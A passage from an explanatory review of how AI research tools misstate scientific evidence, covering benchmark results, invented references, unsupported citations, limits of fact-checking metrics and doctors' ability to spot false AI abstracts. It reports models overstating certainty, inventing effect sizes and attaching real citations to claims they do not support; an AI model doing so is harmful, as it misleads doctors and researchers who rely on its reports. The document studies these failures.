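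Other conclusions misstated how certain the evidence was. Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". The review found inconclusive evidence, of low or very low certainty, about the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Gemini's sentence also mentioned risk factors, for which the evidence may be better, but lowering a risk factor does not necessarily prevent heart attacks.

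A third group of conclusions was too general. On programmes for children under ten with obesity, Sonar Reasoning Pro reported "clinically meaningful" reductions in body mass index and consistent improvements in activity, diet and knowledge. The review concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

To find where the errors began, the team then examined 20 logs of the systems' searches and the text those searches returned. Eighteen contained synthesis failures. Some systems turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment worked, even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Others invented numbers, as in the case of Illingworth's 27%, reporting precise effect sizes or risk reductions that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved.

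In six of the 20 logs, the system searched or selected studies badly, for example by choosing an older study over newer and better evidence, or by including patients the question didn't cover. Some logs must have contained both kinds of failure, since the counts add up to more than 20. Most of the errors therefore happened after the system had found relevant material, although its coverage was often incomplete.

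The sample is small, and SciConBench does not report how many logs contain made-up statistics. Its main scores do not separate these out either, because an invented effect size might count as a contradiction or merely as an unsupported claim. The paper is good evidence that models still invent findings when they synthesise scientific texts, but it does not show how often.

### Tools that the public and doctors use

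The team put the same 268 questions to Google AI Overview, which shows an answer above search results, to Google AI Mode, which offers a longer exchange, and to OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. The team did not block the Cochrane reviews in any of these runs.

| Tool | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction | Individual facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% | 5.5% |
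| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59.0% | 6.2% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 50.8% | 3.0% |

OpenEvidence did best, covering about half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Its F1 was close to the 0.508 that o3-deep-research reached with open access. This suggests that the low scores in the main test did not come only from the search tools the team built.

Jung and colleagues attribute the contradictions to poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the reviews were available on the web. But the tools may not have opened every review, and some may have been behind a paywall. The request also asked each tool to discuss the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. A tool that did so would write many sentences with no counterpart in a short Cochrane summary.

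### Real citations for unsupported claims

An invented finding is easier to believe when a citation follows it. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The drug reduces strokes by 20%" with a link to a trial of a blood-pressure drug. The link works, and the paper is about the right drug, but the trial did not count strokes.

Such a mismatch can occur when an agent cites a page after reading only a search snippet, as GPT-5.6 Luna often did in the smoothing study. It can also occur when an agent writes a claim from memory and then attaches a source on the same topic, or takes a number from one source and cites another. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that, for papers written by AI agents, thousands of result entries can contain the same value for different quantities, so finding a number in the source does not prove that it refers to the quantity in the claim.

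Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the mismatch in reports on questions from two general research benchmarks. A program picked out each sentence with a citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives results for six of the 14 models.

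| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but that page supported the sentence citing it less than half the time. Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures how faithful a sentence is to the page it cites.

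More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (requests to search or open a page). As the limit rose from 2 to 10 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 46% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 74% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of cited pages that were on topic stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models mixed up facts as they gathered more sources.

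The scoring may account for some of the fall. The judge compares a sentence with one cited page at a time. If a sentence combines results from three papers and cites all three, no single page supports the whole sentence, so all three citations fail. An agent that reads more may write more sentences like that. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The team checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to adjust the judge's instructions.

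The DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues can distinguish a misplaced citation from a claim with no support. It builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them. If a statement cites source 2 but only source 4 supports it, changing the citation fixes the error, but that won't work if no source supports the statement.

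Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. For You.com's research agent, 74.6% of statements had no support in any listed source. For Perplexity's, the figure was 97.5%, which is hard to reconcile with citation accuracy of at least 40% unless nearly all of its correct citations were attached to a handful of statements. The model judge's labels correlated at only 0.62 with people's on 100 checks, and about 15% of the links failed to load. These 2025 results are better evidence that the problem was widespread than of the exact rate for any product.

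### References that do not exist

A model can also invent a source, with a plausible title, authors and journal. This is easier to detect than an unsupported claim about a real paper, because anyone can search for a title, while checking the claim requires understanding the paper.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, first in large publication databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match, for example because of formatting errors or because no database lists the source. The team therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models became common, and counted only the increase above that baseline as invented. If 0.5% had failed to match before and 0.9% failed later, they would estimate that 0.4% of the later references were invented.

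By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was:

| Collection | Contents | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles | 0.27% |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a total and cannot show that any particular reference was invented. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the view that language models caused much of the increase.

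Most papers with invented references contained only a few, among many real ones. Authors who cited them tended to have published less before, and the invented references disproportionately credited researchers who were already prominent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors are accepting a model's mix of real and invented references without checking each one.

The theory that models make errors about facts seen only once in training does not explain these inventions well. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as reference lists and its authors' web pages, so Kalai and colleagues would expect models to memorise it. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

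Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv passed its moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Searching for each title would catch many of them, but it would not catch a false finding of "20% fewer strokes" attributed to a real blood-pressure trial.

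## Why checking sentence by sentence misses these errors

Catching a false finding attributed to a real trial requires comparing the sentence with the paper. Programs usually do this one small fact at a time. This catches a claim of "20% fewer strokes" when the trial never counted strokes, but it can miss errors in a summary whose individual facts all appear in the paper.

### The standard check

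Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave this check its best-known form. Their method, FActScore, splits a text into atomic facts, compares each one with a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports:

FActScore = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the text

A model's score is the average over its texts, leaving out requests that it declined to answer.

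FActScore checks atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

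Those systems are long out of date, but newer ones use versions of the same method. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two of them. SAFE replaces vague references before checking a fact, and VeriScore leaves out statements that nobody could verify.

FActScore rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates:

- nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact
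- every fact matters equally
- the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap

Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but scientific papers often don't. Min and colleagues suggest the method could check statements about scientific findings against the literature, but they warn that it does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict.

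The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England correctly describes her parents and her exclusion from the line of succession, but omits how she regained her place and became queen. Every fact it states passes the check, so the omission doesn't lower its score. Min and colleagues left measuring missing facts to later work.

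### A misleading summary with a perfect score

Suppose a model summarises the made-up blood-pressure trial in two sentences: "The trial randomised 180 adults over 65 to the drug or a placebo. At 12 weeks, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg."

| Atomic fact | Where the paper supports it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial randomised 180 adults | Methods | Pass |
| They were over 65 | Methods | Pass |
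| The comparison was with a placebo | Methods | Pass |
| The drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg | Results for the 140 completers | Pass |
| The measurement came at 12 weeks | Results | Pass |

The score is 5 ÷ 5, or 1.0. But anyone who reads the two sentences together will think the drug worked across the 180 adults, when the trial actually found no difference in that group.

A stricter checker might reject the fourth fact if it also had the result for all 180. But many checkers receive only the few passages that a search program retrieves for each fact, and the sentence containing "4 mmHg" is the closest match. A checker that received both results would have to choose which one to judge the fact by. That choice is debatable, and the two results support different verdicts, so the first and third assumptions both fail.

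The second assumption, that all facts have equal weight, can give the worse summary a higher score. Suppose another model correctly reports both results but writes that the trial excluded people with liver disease, when it actually excluded people with kidney disease. If the summary's other seven facts are correct, it scores 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88. The misleading summary scores higher, even though a doctor would learn far more from this one.

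### Single claims and long texts

Checking one fact at a time suits the simpler task of verifying individual scientific claims, which *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defined. Its dataset, SciFact, has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Each claim concerns one aspect of a scientific subject and must be checkable from a single source. The annotators split compound claims, so a sentence about how far the coronavirus travels in droplets and how long it stays in the air would become two claims.

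Other annotators then read each claim alongside an abstract and chose one of three labels: supports, refutes or not enough information. If they chose supports or refutes, they marked the sentences that justified the label. About 94% of these justifications were one sentence long, and none had more than three. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.75).

Wadden and colleagues used abstracts partly because earlier attempts to annotate whole papers had produced low agreement. In one attempt, experts marking the passages relevant to a citation agreed only 21.7% of the time.

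No claim in SciFact has both supporting and opposing abstracts, but Wadden and colleagues found such a conflict when they tried their program on claims about COVID-19. For a claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had helped patients, the program found one abstract reporting a fall in virus levels and another reporting that the treatment had failed. Each SciFact label describes how one abstract bears on a claim. Wadden and colleagues point out that an overall verdict would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

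A synthesis differs from a SciFact claim in four ways that matter for checking.

| | Single claim | Long synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the evidence | Usually one sentence of one abstract | Scattered over methods, tables and footnotes, or over several papers |
| Dependence between statements | Each claim stands alone | One statement can change how readers understand another |
| Role of omission | Small, because nobody expects one claim to cover a whole paper | Large, because a missing result can change the conclusion |
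| Verdict | Supports, refutes or not enough information | Often a matter of degree, as on the five-point scale for smoothing |

### True facts that add up to a false account

The simplest error of this kind merges two people with the same name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football coach's death year. No such person existed, but the biography scores 100% when each fact is checked separately, because Wikipedia supports both dates.

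Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then checks every fact in the group against only the Wikipedia page that best fits the group. When people applied this method by hand, two open models scored 8 to 16 percentage points lower than under FActScore.

The same idea would help with a synthesis that combines the participants of one trial with the result of another. It wouldn't help with the two-sentence summary of the blood-pressure trial, because all five facts come from the same paper. For that summary, the program would have to group facts by analysis, keeping results for participants who completed the trial separate from results for all participants.

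Facts can also mislead when they are presented in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with MontageLie, a set of 1,303 stories from books and television series. In one example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event did happen.

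To make such summaries, the team had GPT-4o mini list the events of a correct summary in order. A program shuffled the list by a set amount, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time as if it came next. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. People who checked 200 of the false summaries found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

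The table shows how well several checkers separated correct summaries from false ones. The score is the chance, in per cent, that a checker rates a correct summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50.

| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC-Conv, sentence by sentence | 56.54 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
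| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing because it gave nearly every summary a high score. GPT-4o mini scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text than when it checked atomic facts, so splitting the summaries into facts had discarded information that the model could partly use. But its whole-text score of 64 is still poor, and these models are old.

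DoveScore, the team's own method, puts the order back. It separates events from descriptions, checks each fact against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = share of events × accuracy of events × order score + share of descriptions × accuracy of descriptions

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but puts half the event pairs in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 1.0, and DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

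Zheng and colleagues emphasise that DoveScore beat the other text-splitting methods by more than 8 points. But it beat the same model reading the whole text by only 1 point, and did slightly worse than that model on the hardest summaries. All the false summaries also came from one small model, so their errors may differ from those that models make unprompted.

Order matters less in most scientific papers than in stories, though it still matters whether researchers chose their main outcome before or after they saw the data. The summary of the blood-pressure trial puts nothing in the wrong order, so DoveScore would also give it 1.0. D-FActScore and DoveScore each restore one kind of connection that splitting removes, but a paper has many others.

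No general fix is known. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim stays true when a program splits it into smaller claims. It adds that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the original wording implied. The made-up summary misleads in this way, since it implies that the 4 mmHg applies to all 180 people but neither sentence states it.

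### Errors and the structure of a summary

If connections between statements matter, errors might cluster where the connections are densest. Zhong and Litman (2025) looked for this pattern in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*. They examined 3,138 sentences from summaries of government reports and scientific preprints, in which annotators had already labelled the errors.

A program parsed each summary into a tree. The smallest units are roughly clauses. Each branch records how two parts relate, for example as a condition or a contrast, and which part is central and which only supports it. "Pressure fell by 4 mmHg among people who completed treatment" might have two units, with the second limiting the first.

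Of the sentences without errors, 23% had only one unit, compared with 10% of those that named the wrong person or thing and 8% of those with a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place. Mistakes about circumstances, the type closest to a missed premise, therefore tended to occur in more complex sentences. This was not true of sentences that linked statements wrongly, of which 23% had a single unit, the same share as among correct sentences.

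Errors were also more common in sentences lower in the tree, which tend to carry supporting detail. A summary can therefore get its main points right but make mistakes in the details that qualify them.

Zhong and Litman used these findings to improve existing checkers. First, they lowered the scores of sentences that were complex or low in the tree. If a checker gives a sentence 0.80 and the sentence is 0.3 below the average position, its score becomes 0.80 to the power of 1.3, or 0.75. If the sentence's own tree has a height of two, their method then cubes that score, giving 0.42. Second, they divided the source document along the branches of its own tree instead of into fixed-length blocks, so that related passages stayed together.

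The table shows results for one checker, MiniCheck, applied to each sentence. The scores have the same meaning as in the MontageLie test.

| Method | Scientific preprints | Government reports | News from several articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 78.66 | 83.24 | 57.67 |
| With adjusted scores | 79.38 | 84.75 | 56.79 |
| With the source cut by structure | 85.22 | 87.50 | 44.80 |
| With both | 86.32 | 88.05 | 38.45 |

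For scientific preprints, most of the gain came from how the program split the source. A checker is more likely to judge a sentence correctly if it sees the evidence with the text that belongs to it. On news, where the source consists of several separate articles, the same change made the checker worse than guessing, so it may also do harm on a synthesis of several papers. The method still averages the scores of the sentences that are present, so it cannot detect a missing one.

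### Sources that disagree

When a claim is checked against several papers, it can pass because one of them supports it, even if the others contradict it. Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to fix this. It labels each claim against every document separately and gives two numbers. The first, which they used in their test of reports on disputed topics, is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

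In their worked example, each of a response's six claims has a supporting document, so its FActScore is 1.0. Four of the claims also have a document that contradicts them, which makes the first number 0.67 and the second 0.38.

Of the five imagined trials of the blood-pressure drug, two found a benefit overall, two found one only in some participants, and one found none. FActScore would pass the claim "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" because one supporting trial is enough, but ConflictScore would flag it because one trial contradicts it.

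The second number is less reliable here. ConflictScore counts partial support as support, to reward claims that mention exceptions. The two trials that found a benefit only in some participants could therefore both count in favour of the claim, so only one trial in five would contradict it (0.2). A reviewer who counted those two trials against such a broad claim would get three in five (0.6).

ConflictScore also detects conflicts only between documents. If the original trial is the only source, ConflictScore finds no conflict for the claim, even though the paper contains both results.

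To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents, 1,280 of which had conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Its true performance may be better, because 28 of the 50 errors the team examined came from wrong labels in the data. In another 11, a document contradicted itself, as the report of the blood-pressure trial seems to.

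Many of these conflicts were obvious, such as two passages giving different years for the founding of the University of Warsaw. Conflicts between trials that differ in diet, dose or analysis would be harder to label.

The labels can also help a model correct its answers. Four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using ten search results, then answered again after they were given the conflicts that ConflictScore had found. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, more than with instructions alone. However, the program checks every claim against every document, so a report with 50 claims and 40 sources needs 2,000 checks.

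### Facts that are not there

A checker that tests only the facts in a summary cannot detect the ones left out, so it also has to start from the source. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. One splits both the response and the sources into atomic facts and tests which facts follow from which. Another turns the sources into questions and compares the answers that each text gives. The simplest is to give a model the original question, the sources and the response, and ask it what is missing.

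The simplest method worked surprisingly well, though it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret. It also takes far less computation than comparing facts in pairs, which requires 47,800 comparisons for an answer with 20 facts and sources with 200 relevant ones.

A list of missing facts must still separate the important ones from the trivial. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use a model to rate each fact in the sources for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. A missing fact then counts more heavily if its ratings are high.

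Weighting the facts helps only a little. Suppose the report of the blood-pressure trial contains ten relevant facts, and a summary includes all of them except the trial's main finding, the result for the full 180. Without weights, the summary covers 90% of the facts. If the missing result has a weight of 1 and the other nine average 0.5, coverage is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%, which still suggests a good summary with a small gap.

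The measured size of the problem also depends on which facts an answer is expected to contain. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at stating supported facts than at covering all the relevant ones. The six models they tested, all small or old, fit this description on biographies and on one set of general questions. On another set, three of the six did better at covering the relevant facts than at making statements that the evidence supported.

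Research on news suggests that some omissions are easy to repair. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines headlines and images that mislead without stating anything false. Missing background was by far the most common cause, and adding a little was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. For the blood-pressure summary, that could mean adding "among the 140 who completed treatment".

### Fifty claims at 2% each

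Even errors that can be caught by checking each sentence can become likely in a long text. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such reports contain at least one error.

| Claims in the report | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
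| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A model would need an error rate of about 0.2% per claim to have a 90% chance of writing 50 claims without an error. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual share of reports with an error would be lower than in the table.

An average accuracy score doesn't show how serious a model's mistakes are. Even a model that gets 98% of its claims right makes about one mistake in a typical 50-claim report, and its score is the same whether that mistake is in a journal's name or in the main conclusion.

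Misleading combinations can add up even faster, because 50 claims form 1,225 pairs. If only one pair in a thousand gave a false impression, again independently, about 71% of reports would contain at least one such pair, and checking each claim separately would find none of these pairs. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

### What sentence checks do well

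Checking each claim against its source is still the right way to catch many errors. An invented number, a wrong dose or a reversed effect usually appears within one sentence, and the evidence against it is often in one place. Unlike a low grade for a whole report, the check also shows which statement to correct.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge found 65% of the errors that people had marked in a set of model answers when it saw only the answers, and 91% when it also saw the sources. The scoring was generous because a small model decided whether the judge had identified the right error.

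These checks work especially well for calculations. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a program that translates claims about company finances into logic and tests them against the companies' filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while the programs it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

FActScore is also useful for comparing models. The best automatic versions came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, and two versions ranked 13 sources of biographies in nearly the same order. Some of that accuracy came from mistakes in opposite directions cancelling out in the average, which doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular sentence is right.

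## How well programs and people detect the errors

Readers who doubt the summary of the made-up blood-pressure trial can compare it with the paper and find that the 4 mmHg applies only to participants who completed the trial. If they also doubt the paper, they can check it for mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. If they don't have the paper, they can only judge whether the summary sounds right. A program or a person can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

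### Comparing an output with a long source

Companies whose products answer questions about documents often use a small, fast program to check the answers. Most of these checkers can read only about 8,000 tokens, fewer than many scientific papers contain. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended one checker's limit to 32,000 tokens. It reads the source, the question and the answer together, then labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported.

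For the test, the team chose stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens and had a language model write responses based on them. The team then used prompts to insert unsupported statements into half of these responses. The 337 test items averaged about 17,500 tokens.

| Checker | Items with the source cut short | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads up to 32,000 tokens | 0% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
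| Reads up to 8,000 tokens | 95% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Even when given the whole document, the checker missed nearly half of the inserted errors. Its two scores imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of what it flagged was not an error.

Cutting a document from 15,000 tokens to 8,000 removes about half of the evidence, but recall fell by almost nine-tenths, which is more than the missing text seems to explain. The scores imply that the checker flagged very little, rightly or wrongly, whereas a cautious checker would flag any statement whose evidence it could not find. A user would see hardly any warnings and might conclude that the answer was sound.

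A window large enough for the whole source doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate exercise, the extended program reliably recovered a hidden word from an earlier mention up to about 2,000 tokens away, but performed poorly beyond 4,000. In a trial report, the number of dropouts and the main result can easily be further apart than that.

The program's main advantage is speed, since it can check an answer against 24,000 tokens in 63 milliseconds. But it can't detect a missing condition, because it only labels words that are in the answer. For example, it would not flag "the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg" for omitting a condition, because every word has some support in the paper.

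Larger models do better on scientific claims, at least when the claims are clear-cut. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, tested 13 models on policy briefs, which are short accounts of a study for officials. Three of the tasks involved checking:

- 850 claims about the findings of a paper
- 1,000 claims from existing datasets, mostly about health, each with its evidence
- 700 policy implications that a paper either supported or contradicted

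The models tested are all old now. Averaged over these tasks, 12 of them scored between 82 and 86 out of 100, and the smallest, LLaMA-3.1 8B, scored 76.

Every false implication in the policy task contradicts the paper, so the task leaves out the errors that would be hardest to catch. In a model's own brief, an unsupported recommendation may contradict nothing in the paper. One of the papers warned that companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air could make windfall profits and increase inequality. Qwen3-8B's brief recommended public or cooperative ownership of these companies, a recommendation that Wu and colleagues list as an invention. It fits the paper's concerns, so a checker looking for contradictions would probably accept it.

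### What a flag is worth

The value of a warning depends on how common errors are and how accurate the checker is. Suppose 10% of the 300 claims in a set of reports are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and clears 90% of the right ones. It would flag 24 wrong claims and 27 right ones, so just under half of its warnings would be correct.

| | Wrong claims | Right claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
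| Flagged | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| Cleared | 6 | 243 | 249 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Only 24 of the 51 flags (47%) are correct. The checker wrongly flags a small share of the right claims, but there are nine times as many right claims as wrong ones, so this small share produces the other 27 flags.

This checker could still save a lot of work. Someone who looked up only the 51 flagged claims, and judged them all correctly, would remove 24 of the 30 errors. The 249 cleared claims would have an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 10% for all 300 claims. The person would have to check each flagged claim against its source rather than delete it, because deleting them all would remove more true statements than false ones.

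The same checker looks much better or worse when the share of wrong claims changes.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Flags per 300 claims | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 14% |
| 10% | 51 | 47% |
| 50% | 135 | 89% |

Many tests resemble the last row, because researchers need enough errors to measure. A checker with high precision on such a test can still raise too many false alarms in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in training. A checker trained on datasets in which 89% to 100% of responses contained errors flagged correct text too often.

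A team led by Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz told the Chinese reporter Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem because the team had over 97 million references to check.

By early 2026, the team was finding 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. Even at that peak rate, all 2.5 million papers would contain only about 14,000 invented references, but a program that wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand would raise about 97,000 false alarms. The team therefore checked references in several stages, including checks by a language model and independent human reviewers, and Topaz puts the final accuracy at 91%.

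### Finding errors inside a paper

Base rates matter even more when a program searches a paper for mistakes, since most papers contain many sound statements for each serious error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of errors in real scientific manuscripts. Each error had been acknowledged by the manuscript's authors or described in a retraction notice, which is good evidence that it is real. Many involve images, such as a figure that appears twice.

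*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested the tool on the part of SPOT that covers equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, which contains 29 errors in 26 papers. The tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%). A single request to one model found more than half. With so few errors, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 96%.

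The paper suggests that one automatic review of each arXiv manuscript before submission would have caught more than half of these errors. But recall does not measure false alarms. If the tool flagged ten possible errors in every paper, the 26 errors it caught would make up a tenth of its 260 warnings, and authors might stop reading them.

SPOT can also give a program too little or too much credit. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* acknowledges that some real errors in SPOT's papers have no label, so a program that finds one gets no credit. An author's note may also list only some of the results that a mistake affects. A program can name the right theorem for the wrong reason and still appear to have found the error. The paper recommends that an expert check whatever a model flags, particularly in specialised fields.

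Judging whether a study is weak takes a different kind of reading from finding an error in a proof. *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two second-year medical students. They assessed the reports of 12 trials with a standard checklist, and the students did so both with and without GPT-4o's help. Two ear, nose and throat specialists then graded the assessments without knowing who had written them.

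GPT-4o and the students did not differ significantly in the correctness of their yes-or-no answers, in completeness or in overall quality. Twelve trials are too few to detect any but a large difference, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is as good as the students. Second-year students are also a low standard for a task that systematic reviewers spend years learning.

### Authors' mistakes, planted mistakes and models' mistakes

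A high score on SPOT is weak evidence that a program can check a synthesis, because SPOT tests for errors in the paper itself, such as a proof step that fails or two figures that show the same image. A summary can be wrong even if the paper has no errors. The two-sentence summary of the blood-pressure trial doesn't contradict itself, so a program that examined only the summary would find nothing to flag.

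SPOT also contains only errors that somebody noticed and made public. It therefore leaves out subtle mistakes that every reader overlooked, where a program's help would be most valuable.

Planted errors avoid that problem, because the researchers know what they changed. But researchers usually plant an error by adding or altering a statement, so there is a definite place where the text departs from the source. Summarising models often leave something out or broaden a claim instead. In the SmoothScore study, most of the claims the judge flagged had a defensible main point but lacked a qualification.

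A model told to write a convincing falsehood may produce one that is harder to spot than the errors it makes by accident, so planted errors are not always easier to find. A test on planted errors therefore can't show whether a checker will do better or worse on real summaries. To find that out, experts have to mark the errors in summaries that models wrote without being told to make mistakes.

### Judging a text without its source

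A doctor who reads a summary between patients may have no time to open the paper. A survey in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested how well doctors can judge a summary without the paper. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals took part. Each read four medical abstracts written by GPT-5 and indicated whether they would act on them. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations.

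| | Would act on it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ratings of accurate abstracts | 31 (78%) | 9 (23%) |
| 40 ratings of false abstracts | 23 (58%) | 17 (43%) |

In Yesil's survey, doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, a gap of 20 percentage points. Yesil therefore overstates the result in concluding that they fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. However, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.85. This range includes 1, which would mean that the doctors could not tell the two apart, so the survey leaves open whether they could.

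The doctors' other ratings suggest why the task was hard. They scored the false abstracts almost the same as the accurate ones for structure (3.20 against 3.23) and grammar (3.43 against 3.40), and only slightly lower for perceived accuracy (2.88 against 3.15). They tended to act on abstracts that seemed accurate, precise and well organised, but GPT-5 could make false claims seem that way too.

When the doctors chose to act on an abstract, it was accurate 57% of the time. That figure depends on half of the abstracts being false. If only 10% were false, about 92% of the abstracts the same doctors acted on would be accurate. But 90% would be accurate if they acted on every abstract, so their judgement would add only about two percentage points.

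The survey measured what doctors intended to do after reading an abstract, but they might check further before treating a patient. Some may have declined to act on an accurate abstract because they thought one study was too little evidence. The percentages are rough because the survey covered 20 doctors.

Other studies also found that medical training gives limited protection. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of them caught none. They did no better when a mistake would have been more dangerous. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

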